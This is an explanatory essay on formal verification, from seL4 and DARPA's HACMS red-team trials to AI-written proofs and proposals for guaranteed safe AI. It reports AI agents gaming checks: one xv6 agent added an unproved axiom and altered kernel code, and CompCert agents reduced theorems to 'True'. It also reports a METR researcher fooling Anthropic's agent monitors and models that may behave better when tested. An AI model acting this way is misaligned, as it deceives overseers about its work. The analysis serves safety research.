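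In the summer of 2026, researchers found several soundness bugs in Lean. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of an OpenAI model, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited an error in Lean's kernel, according to the Lean team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The team released a fix an hour after receiving a reduced version of the exploit. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI testing later found three more soundness problems.

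Other errors can mislead users without affecting the proof-checking kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits used a flaw in one of Lean's text-handling functions to make a nonsensical proof of that theorem appear to have been checked.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that such cases undermine the whole approach, because a user of Lean has to trust Lean's kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system beneath it. Users do have to trust all three, and the list resembles the one that follows from Thompson's attack. But the people who exploited these bugs wrote their proofs for that purpose. Someone honestly trying to prove an operating system kernel correct would be very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, and to do so exactly where that kernel has a flaw.

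The bugs are a bigger concern when the proof comes from someone with a reason to cheat, or from an AI system that will submit whatever passes. The usual remedy is to run the proof through a second, independently written checker, much as Wheeler used a second compiler. Lean's alternative checker, nanoda, did not have the bug that Kumar exploited, but it had a different one, and according to Lean's notes on the fix, Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against an attacker who can study both beforehand.

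### What changed after A1

seL4 has the code proof that A1 left out, partly because the tools improved. Isabelle checks every step, whereas some members of the LOCK team doubted that Gypsy's checking was sound. The seL4 team also has a computer recheck all the proofs whenever somebody changes the code, which partly answers Neumann's objection that a system would have moved on before anyone had finished verifying it.

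Changes still take a lot of work when they affect many parts of the kernel. Klein and colleagues took a day to add a system call that combined a few existing ones, and about a week to adjust the proof. Support for interrupts and ARM's memory tables took several months to design and write, and one and a half to two person-years to verify. A new kind of capability for replying to messages took about a person-year to verify because it broke properties that many existing proofs relied on.

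Hardware had also become more suitable. seL4 runs on ordinary ARM chips, without the special equipment that SCOMP and LOCK needed. But the complexity of modern processors has caused new problems, and both of the July 2026 flaws in verified versions involved managing the processor's internal state.

Much of the difference is that the seL4 team chose a smaller target. LOCK's developers had to provide everything the Orange Book required, including labels. seL4 has less than a tenth as much code as LOCK's trusted computing base and leaves out labels, files and drivers. But a system built on seL4 still depends on whichever of these it uses.

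A correct specification is as necessary as it was under A1. Klein and colleagues accept that a refinement proof can't show that they built the right system, and that no formal proof could fully do so, because "the right system" is not a formal concept. They also proved integrity and confidentiality, because readers can judge statements of those properties more easily than a complete description of a kernel. The statements still depend on the builder's policy, just as Bell and LaPadula's theorem depended on sensible rules for changing labels.

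Formal descriptions of hardware can be wrong too, and specifications can be incomplete. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which reports a proof for the teaching kernel xv6, mentions an error in the formal model of the RISC-V processor that was found during the work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and verified. One program, which encodes cryptographic data, passed every check although it was correct for only one of the standard's parameter sets. The proof was valid, but nobody had specified that the program should work for the others.

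## Verified software in use: HACMS, later deployments and proofs written by AI

From 2012 to 2017 DARPA (formerly ARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to test whether verified software could protect real vehicles. The programme's three managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), write in *The HACMS program* that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to the decision to fund it.

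### Rebuilding a helicopter's software

The researchers worked on vehicles in pairs, experimenting on an open one and later applying the same methods to a restricted one. The aircraft were a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot aboard. Each ended up with a flight computer that steered and a mission computer that handled the camera and the radio link to the ground.

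Little Bird's original mission software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains how Boeing's engineers changed it in stages. They first ran the whole system, including Linux, in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step added no security by itself. They then split the system into partitions with only the connections each one needed. Finally, they rewrote the critical partitions as small programs running directly on seL4 and left the camera software in its own Linux virtual machine.

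The result resembles Rushby's separate machines joined by a few wires. On the quadcopter, for example, every message to the flight computer had to pass through one small program that checked whether an authorised user had sent it. Attackers who took over the camera software could send false images, but they could not read the encryption keys or send commands to the flight computer.

Only some of the software was proved correct. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, and seL4's developers describe the final helicopter roughly as follows.

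| Part of Little Bird | Software | Grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | seL4 | Code proof |
| Radio messages, encryption and mission management | Rewritten in Ivory, a new language | Memory safety, but no general proof that the programs do the right thing |
| Network software | Ordinary C | Careful coding; the traffic is encrypted, so a compromised network program could not forge commands |
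| Camera software | Linux in a virtual machine | None; the designers assumed that attackers would control it |
| Flight computer's operating system | VxWorks, a commercial product | No proof; the mission computer shields it from outside contact |
| Outer layer of flight control | Rewritten in Ivory | Memory safety |

Software tools generated the code that connected these parts, along with proofs that seL4's settings matched the designers' diagram of the partitions. The proofs covered only one of the kinds of connection the partitions used. The last step, arguing from the diagram that the aircraft was secure, was informal.

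### Six weeks with the source code

A red team, or tiger team, tested every vehicle at the start of the programme and again after each of its three phases. Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, led the team, which included professional penetration testers from Assured Information Security. DARPA assumed that attackers would know everything about the design but have no physical access to the vehicle, and that the hardware worked correctly.

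| Trial | What the attackers had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | Six weeks with the vehicles, documents and source code | They found serious flaws in every vehicle, took over the quadcopter in flight and broke into Little Bird's software within an hour |
| After phase 1 | Six weeks with the documents and source code, attacking the quadcopter by radio | They found no way in |
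| After phase 2 | The same, plus administrator rights in the Linux partition of both aircraft | They destroyed the quadcopter's camera software in flight but could not leave the partition or disturb the flying |
| Phase 3 flights | A rigged USB device and rigged camera software aboard Little Bird | The helicopter kept to its course |

In February 2017 Little Bird flew under attack with a safety pilot aboard, who never touched the controls.

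Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable flaws in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) says the builders had reached an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but it lists remaining weaknesses in the vehicles. Some were in communications, much of which DARPA had ruled out of scope. Others arose because engineers misunderstood what the tools guaranteed.

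The remaining failures came from faulty specifications. A geofence is software that keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, and Fisher and colleagues say Little Bird's was proved correct. The red team still got one of the aircraft to violate its geofence because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. It also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the designers had modelled its braking badly.

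### What a failed attack is worth

In 1972 Anderson's panel knew of no tiger team that had failed to break into its target. The HACMS trials are better evidence of security than an ordinary failed attack because the same team had already broken into the original vehicles. It also had the source code and, in phase 2, started from inside the machine, so a lack of skill or information can't explain its failure.

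But six weeks is much less time than a government could spend, and the trials did not cover attacks that DARPA had excluded, such as tampering with the hardware. The red team also reported its findings throughout to the builders, who fixed many flaws between trials. The security of the final vehicles therefore came partly from penetrate and patch.

The trials also can't show how much of the protection came from the proofs and how much from the partitions. Nobody gave the red team the same design on an unverified kernel, and that system might have held for six weeks too. The argument for the verified kernel is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how long or how cleverly someone attacks, but no trial can confirm that directly.

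DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hackers' convention in 2021 and invited anyone to break in. Nobody succeeded, the programme manager Ray Richards told Air Force Magazine. The result adds little to the evidence from earlier trials, in which professionals had much longer.

### Verified parts in products

DARPA wanted defense contracts to require proofs, so that companies would learn the methods and use them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. DARPA says parts of the US government and of the defense and commercial industries have adopted the tools. Fisher recalls in *Formal Methods at Scale* that Congress also told the Department of Defense to study such methods. But a study is much weaker than a purchasing requirement, and the Orange Book's drafters had also counted on government demand. DARPA's later programme PROVERS aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary software engineers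 and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when code changes.

Cryptographic routines are probably the most widely used verified code. They are short, their correct behaviour has a precise mathematical definition, and many programs can share them. One verified routine for checking messages has 407 lines of code and 14,400 lines of proof, and Fisher and colleagues report that it runs as fast as the version in OpenSSL, a common unverified library. Mozilla began using code from HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, in its Firefox browser in 2017. Google's Chrome uses arithmetic code from Fiat Cryptography, a project that generates code together with proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that newer libraries such as libcrux also reuse HACL\* code. The proofs cover only a few thousand of the millions of lines in Firefox and Chrome, so neither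 browser is verified as a whole.

Products built on seL4 need the same caution. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists several:

- **SureVoice Solid**, from the company MEP, carries voice traffic between air traffic or maritime controllers and the crews they talk to.
- **KOS**, from Kry10, is an operating system for connected devices in critical roles.
- **Atoll**, which the Swiss company Neutrality is still developing, would separate customers' virtual machines on data-centre computers with hundreds of processor cores.

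In each case only the kernel has proofs, and they hold only for the configurations they cover. MEP says it chose seL4 to guarantee that its system is always available. The kernel's proofs show that one partition can't corrupt another, but they don't show that the voice software in a partition keeps running. Cars appear on the foundation's list only in the caption of a picture of a model from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. The kernel in Apple's Secure Enclave also belongs to the L4 family, but seL4's proofs don't apply to it.

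The foundation, which has an interest in promoting the kernel, says that many other uses are secret, so its list is probably incomplete. Still, the products it lists are mostly specialised, as STOP and GEMSOS were.

### What still limits adoption

A kernel is only a small part of a product. Builders also need drivers, network software and file systems, which they must verify, rewrite in a safer language or isolate in a partition. HACMS mostly did the last two. This approach works when the security property depends on keeping parts separate, but helps much less when it depends on what a large program does with its data. seL4's developers accept that the returns diminish if too many large components have to be trusted, and they proposed a library of verified components that other builders could reuse.

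Verification work continues as the code changes, since each change may require new proofs. Making the code faster adds to this work, because developers write special routes for common cases and each route needs its own proof. Fisher and colleagues say that verifiers therefore usually stop optimizing once the code is fast enough.

There were also few people to do the work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide in formal methods of any kind.

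Buyers' low demand for assurance remains the hardest obstacle to assess. Fisher and colleagues point out that society has mostly not held software companies responsible for the damage that flaws cause, so the companies save little by preventing it. They expected full proofs to remain too expensive for products such as web entertainment, where reaching the market early matters more. seL4's developers claim that teams can now build systems like Little Bird's for less than the cost of traditional testing. If so, low demand would matter less, because companies could choose the method to save money. But the claim concerns systems that separation alone can protect, and HACMS had DARPA funding and help from the kernel's own developers.

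### Proofs written by AI

Language models address the problems of expertise and upkeep because they can write proofs and a checker can reject the bad ones. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tested a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines. The model proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from seL4's Isabelle proofs. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The test was easier than real work because people had already stated the theorems and the model received the definitions and lemmas relevant to each.

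A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) presented a seL4 theorem that human experts had proved in three steps but the language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle.

Agents that ran the checker themselves and kept working for days did far better. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used Claude to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. Their theorem is about the compiled machine code and allows for several processor cores, interrupts, disk access and power failures. It implies, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. The theorem does not guarantee that the system prints anything at all, or that one program can't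 learn another's secrets.

In November, *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that one expert directing many agents had moved the core of CompCert from Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, to Lean. Of the expert's 1,071 interventions, 88.8 percent were about organising the work and only three gave technical direction.

| Project | Size | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
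| seL4, original code proof | 8,700 lines of C | 11 person-years, plus 9 on general tools |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | Two researchers over 102 days, including the general framework |
| CompCert, first verified version | 42,000 lines, including proofs | 3 person-years |
| CompCert moved to Lean, with AI agents | 149,038 lines, including proofs | One expert directing the main work for about six weeks |

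If the two MIT researchers had worked all 102 days, they would have spent just under one person-year. That is about a twentieth of the effort on seL4, although the two projects proved different things. The agents also wrote much longer proofs, with 1.6 million lines for xv6, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 19 in the original seL4 proofs. The comparison for CompCert is weaker, because the agents had a finished proof to follow. But both AI projects took weeks or months, whereas teams had once needed years for such programs.

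Smaller programs have become cheap to verify. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in a public benchmark of Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes one researcher who spent five weeks directing agents on a chain running from an application through a verified compiler to a processor design ready for manufacture. Nobody reviewed the proofs by hand. Hickey states what was verified for each link separately, so a reader still has to check that the links fit together.

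Agents can also update proofs when a program changes, which bears on Neumann's old objection that systems change faster than anyone can verify them. Wang and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 24 hours to make the Lean version of CompCert produce faster programs without breaking the compiler's correctness theorem. The resulting programs ran 11.7 percent faster than those from the original CompCert on a set of small tests and 6.9 percent faster on ten larger ones. When the same model worked on the Rocq version, the gains were 2.3 and 2.2 percent. The difference may be partly luck, since the model made only one attempt on each version, but in both cases it changed the compiler substantially and kept the proof valid.

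AI agents have also exposed errors in the proof checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude, under close supervision, wrote a new checker for Lean and proved that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. The proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime the checker depends on, so Lean also ships a version written in Rust. An error would have to affect both versions to go unnoticed, so the specification accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

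### Whether specifications became cheaper

When the agents in the CompCert project first translated the theorems into Lean, they reduced 1,091 of them to the statement "True". "True" is trivial to prove, so Lean would have accepted the proofs, and the project's builds had not flagged the problem. Other agents, told to compare the translation with the original, found the errors. The expert held back most of the proof work until the definitions had been reviewed this way repeatedly. Such a review needs an original to compare against, which someone specifying a new program does not have.

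One of the xv6 agents made a related mistake when asked to prove correct a routine that contained a bug. It missed the bug, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement assumed without proof, to get past the difficulty. The researchers had a program that listed every axiom behind the main theorem, which makes such additions easy to spot. The agents also chose poor abstractions. They described the file system in terms of individual bytes on the disk, and could finish the proofs only after the researchers made them define files and directories.

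The agents did save the researchers some work on specifications. Most of the specifications in xv6 describe single functions, and if one is wrong in a way that matters, the proof of the main theorem fails. The researchers could therefore leave much of the writing to the agents and check it lightly. They also asked agents to prove rough drafts that they expected to be wrong, because they could see what to fix from where the proof failed. But strengthening a specification could mean changing many files, and each attempt took about an hour. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

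People still write the main theorem and describe the world around the program. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) observed in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that cheaper proofs have made specification and modelling the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the projects above support their argument. The VeriContest result came from a benchmark that supplied the specifications, and the company behind the result doesn't yet know how far the low cost carries over to customers' programs, whose specifications someone has to write from scratch.

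Proof can't show whether a model of the world is right, so the xv6 researchers tested theirs. They ran short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and proved that their model allowed each result they observed. The HACMS ground vehicle similarly needed testing. Its designers could have found the error in their braking model by measuring how quickly the vehicle stopped.

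## What the Orange Book record suggests for verified AI safety

Some AI researchers want similar proofs for AI systems, which often act among people and are therefore much harder to model than a vehicle's brakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general version of the idea. Its 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

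The case against relying on tests for AI safety is close to what Anderson's panel said about tiger teams in 1972. Testers can find failures, but they can't show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety rules within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trap door in an AI model that is practically impossible to find without knowing what triggers it.

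### What guaranteed safe AI requires

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is.
- **Safety specification.** A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, such as a limit on the probability that someone gets hurt.
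- **Verifier.** A procedure that produces evidence, ideally a proof that anyone can check, that the system meets the specification in the modelled world.

In a simple version, the designers choose a set W of world models that they consider possible, a specification S and a tolerable probability of failure δ. The verifier then has to establish, for every w in W,

P(the system violates S in w) ≤ δ.

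One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease, and the verifier checks that the risk from each requested sequence is below a cautious limit.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, also among the 17 authors, had made a related proposal in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would start with simple chips, sensors and memory devices that have physics-based proofs, and combine them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Some near-term goals are modest, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that run only in a permitted place.

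These proposals involve proofs about quite different things. A proof about the AI model would cover what a neural network outputs for every possible input. Researchers can prove this for some networks, such as those that control machines. One method is to find a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the machine a number that is lowest at the desired state. If the controller always makes the number fall, the machine has to settle in that state. Finding such a function is hard, but checking it is much easier.

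A verifier can prove that an action's effects are safe in a model of the world without anyone understanding the network that proposed it. The verifier checks each action the AI proposes and blocks any it can't show to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier than understanding the network, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

A proof about the ordinary software and hardware around the AI doesn't require a description of good behaviour. Designers could treat an AI model as HACMS treated the camera software on the Little Bird helicopter, and rely on a verified kernel to contain it. Existing methods come closest to achieving this, but the proof would show only where information can go. If the model may send email, the proof doesn't cover what it writes. LOCK's mail guard had the same gap.

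### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks the AI's proposed actions.

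In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA had moved the £18 million set aside for this training into tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

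The programme's first target is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite HACMS as a precedent, and ARIA had chosen Kathleen Fisher, one of the managers of HACMS, as its next chief executive.

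ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at £59 million and still lists work on certifying AI agents, but most of the attention has moved from proving what AI does to using AI to prove things about other systems. This shift is better evidence that governments weren't ready to require gatekeepers than it is about whether gatekeepers could work. On the second question it is weak evidence, since ARIA changed course before anyone had tried one at scale.

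### When the specification is wrong

Lipner called the Orange Book's history a "cautionary tale" for people who want to mandate better cybersecurity, and judged that its negatives appeared to outweigh its positives. Lipner's article does not discuss AI, so extending the warning to AI safety is an inference from the record. One such inference concerns specifications:

1. A proof guarantees only the property that its specification states.
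2. Specialists can agree on a formal specification that leaves out something they care about.
3. An AI system could therefore have a valid proof and still do harm.

The Bell-LaPadula model supports the second premise, because McLean's System Z met the model's definition of security while letting anyone read anything. Lipner argues that the Orange Book diverted researchers into "blind alleys", including formal models of mandatory security.

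Specifications for AI may have to define much vaguer things than who can read a file. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. An easily measured substitute for harm might work in normal use but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

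Their answer is that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that regulators and the public can challenge a published one. AI could also help by generating cases in which two proposed specifications conflict. McLean's criticism shows the value of publication, because he could construct System Z only from a published, exact definition. But his paper on System Z appeared in 1987, four years after the Orange Book had adopted the model's policy, so public scrutiny is more useful before a specification becomes part of a standard. The argument also has much less force against narrow specifications, since nobody seriously disputes what it means for a kernel to keep two programs apart.

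### What the world model leaves out

Covert channels leaked data from systems that satisfied their security model. An AI system could similarly do harm through a part of the world its designers had not modelled.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

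(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a thousand and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37 percent. A guarantee of 99.9 percent over a million steps would need ε to be about one in a billion. The true probability of safety may be much higher, since an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm. But it is hard to see how anyone would measure ε for a model of human behaviour.

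Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raised a broader objection. Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, so they can't give strong guarantees about the physical world, and that nobody can collect complete and precise enough data about the systems that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe.

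Proponents of verified AI safety have three replies. First, every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Second, the model can allow for people's unpredictability by including every way they might behave. Third, an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must live in a world predictable enough to model.

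The reply about explicit assumptions is sound, and seL4's published list of assumptions shows their value, since the flaws found in verified versions were in areas on that list. Allowing for all human behaviour would make a proof more reliable but could make it impossible to prove anything useful, because no message is provably safe if a person might do anything after reading it. The reply about dangerous AI does not account for the difference between attack and defence. An attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, whereas a world model has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

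### When the evaluation is out of date

Blacker spent five years in evaluation, and customers who patched Windows 2000 against the Blaster worm were no longer running the certified version. AI models change faster than either system did. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The owner of such an application can't keep the assessed configuration fixed.

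Guaranteed safe AI lets the developer replace the model freely if the verifier checks each action before the AI carries it out, because the guarantee then doesn't depend on which model proposed the action. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect most of the work to be done once, in writing specifications and building verification methods, after which checking each new system would take little effort. They suggest authorising systems for limited periods and verifying them again before each renewal.

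The lag would then affect the world model instead. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety figures. They propose monitoring for signs that the model has become inaccurate and switching to a simpler backup controller. That works for a car, which can pull over, but it is less clear what the backup would be for an AI that gives medical advice.

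### Requirements that nobody enforces

Honeywell's Bonneau said that agencies asked for strong security and then waived the requirement. Verified AI could be called for and then dropped in the same way, because a developer that skips an expensive safety measure saves money while others bear much of the risk. Ammann writes that a proof's value is limited by how many people are willing to act on it.

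Legislators can make safety measures compulsory, and some have begun to. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, although the audits don't start until 2028. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, under voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

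The Orange Book also had official backing, but agencies could meet the 1987 requirement for C2 systems by buying what they would have bought anyway. A legal duty therefore helps only if it demands more than developers already do and somebody can refuse a product that falls short. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists both among the gaps in Britain's rules. The missing provisions include independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop a developer.

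### Levels and labels

Windows 2000's EAL4 certificate was accurate, but buyers who saw only the level could easily miss that it assumed a "non-hostile" user community. The same could happen with assurance levels for AI systems.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which Dalrymple and colleagues use, run in the opposite direction from the Orange Book's classes. A higher Orange Book class meant stronger grounds for trusting a system, while a higher AI Safety Level means that a model could do more damage and needs more protection.

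Dalrymple and colleagues also propose scales for the three components of a guarantee, which are closer to assurance levels.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no explicit model | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
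| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a reliable limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at level 8 or above on its scale as strong enough. Even extensive testing falls below that level unless the testers can calculate how much they have left uncovered.

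Separate scales avoid the Orange Book's mistake of tying assurance to a fixed set of features, but they also let a vendor advertise only its best score. A system could have a level 9 verifier, which proves a limit on the probability of failure, but a level 1 world model, which is an opaque simulator trained on data. The proof would then apply only to the simulator. A buyer would need all three scores, and the lowest would matter most.

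The verifier scale also has no separate step for whether a proof covers the design or the running code, which was the difference between A1 and the abandoned class A2. Ammann raises a version of this problem, noting that people who accept a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system they are using.

Lipner notes that the drafters removed the examples of real systems from each class in the Orange Book before publication, so evaluators had to interpret the wording without them and argued with manufacturers for years. Anyone who defines similar classes for AI could publish a few worked ratings of real systems with the definitions.

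### METR and the tiger teams

Today's developers mostly assess advanced AI without proofs. Some use safety cases, which Lee and colleagues define as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an argument of this kind about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, the AI counterpart of a trap door, is low. The claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" where Dalrymple and colleagues would want a number with a proof.

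METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

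Karger and Schell's 1974 verdict on Multics similarly held only if nobody with a Secret clearance would attack the machine. Such a judgement depends on the attacker being weak or well-intentioned, so it stops holding when the attacker changes. AI models are quickly becoming more capable, which makes the October verdict less durable than the one on Multics.

Reading an argument is closer to what the Orange Book's evaluators did than to the work of a tiger team, but METR has done tiger-team work too. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and with modest effort disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR added that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find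 the same attack very hard.

METR's access has improved. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review covered models as of 15 July and was published 113 days later, in November.

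These reviews have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and then published a second review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. This process, a form of penetrate and patch, improves the argument, but like the attacks on Multics, it can't show that no serious flaw remains.

An AI model might recognise a test and behave better during it, a further difficulty that the tiger teams did not face with Multics. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment. A model that misbehaves only outside tests resembles Karger and Schell's trap door, which required a 72-bit key, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal the misbehaviour.

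### Where the comparison breaks down

Anderson estimated that insecure computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year, a loss it could tolerate. Dalrymple and colleagues cite experts who think that advanced AI could threaten human survival. If they are right, society should be willing to pay far more for assurance than the buyers of the 1980s were. But most of the people who would benefit are not the customers, so a company that pays for proofs could still lose business to one that doesn't. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for regulation more than they change the market.

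Proofs have also become much cheaper since AI started writing them. The low sales of SCOMP and the cancellation of Digital's kernel are therefore poor guides to what companies would do if proof added little to the price. But as verification scales up, in Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is funding tools to help people review those specs and assumptions.

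Other differences make AI harder to verify than anything the Orange Book covered. Programmers wrote the code of SCOMP and seL4 with reasons for thinking it would work, whereas developers train a neural network towards a simple goal, such as predicting the next word, and then, as Lee and colleagues put it, discover what it can do. There is no readable program to verify, and there may be no compact reason why the network behaves well.

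Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that researchers might extract a network's methods and rewrite them as ordinary code they could verify. This is still mostly an aspiration for large models. Proofs about the software around a model don't depend on it, and Lee and colleagues include formal methods among the kinds of evidence a safety case can use. A developer could prove that a model can't leave its sandbox except through approved connections, and support other claims with tests and outside reviews. Evaluators such as METR would still have to judge whether what the model sends through those connections is safe.
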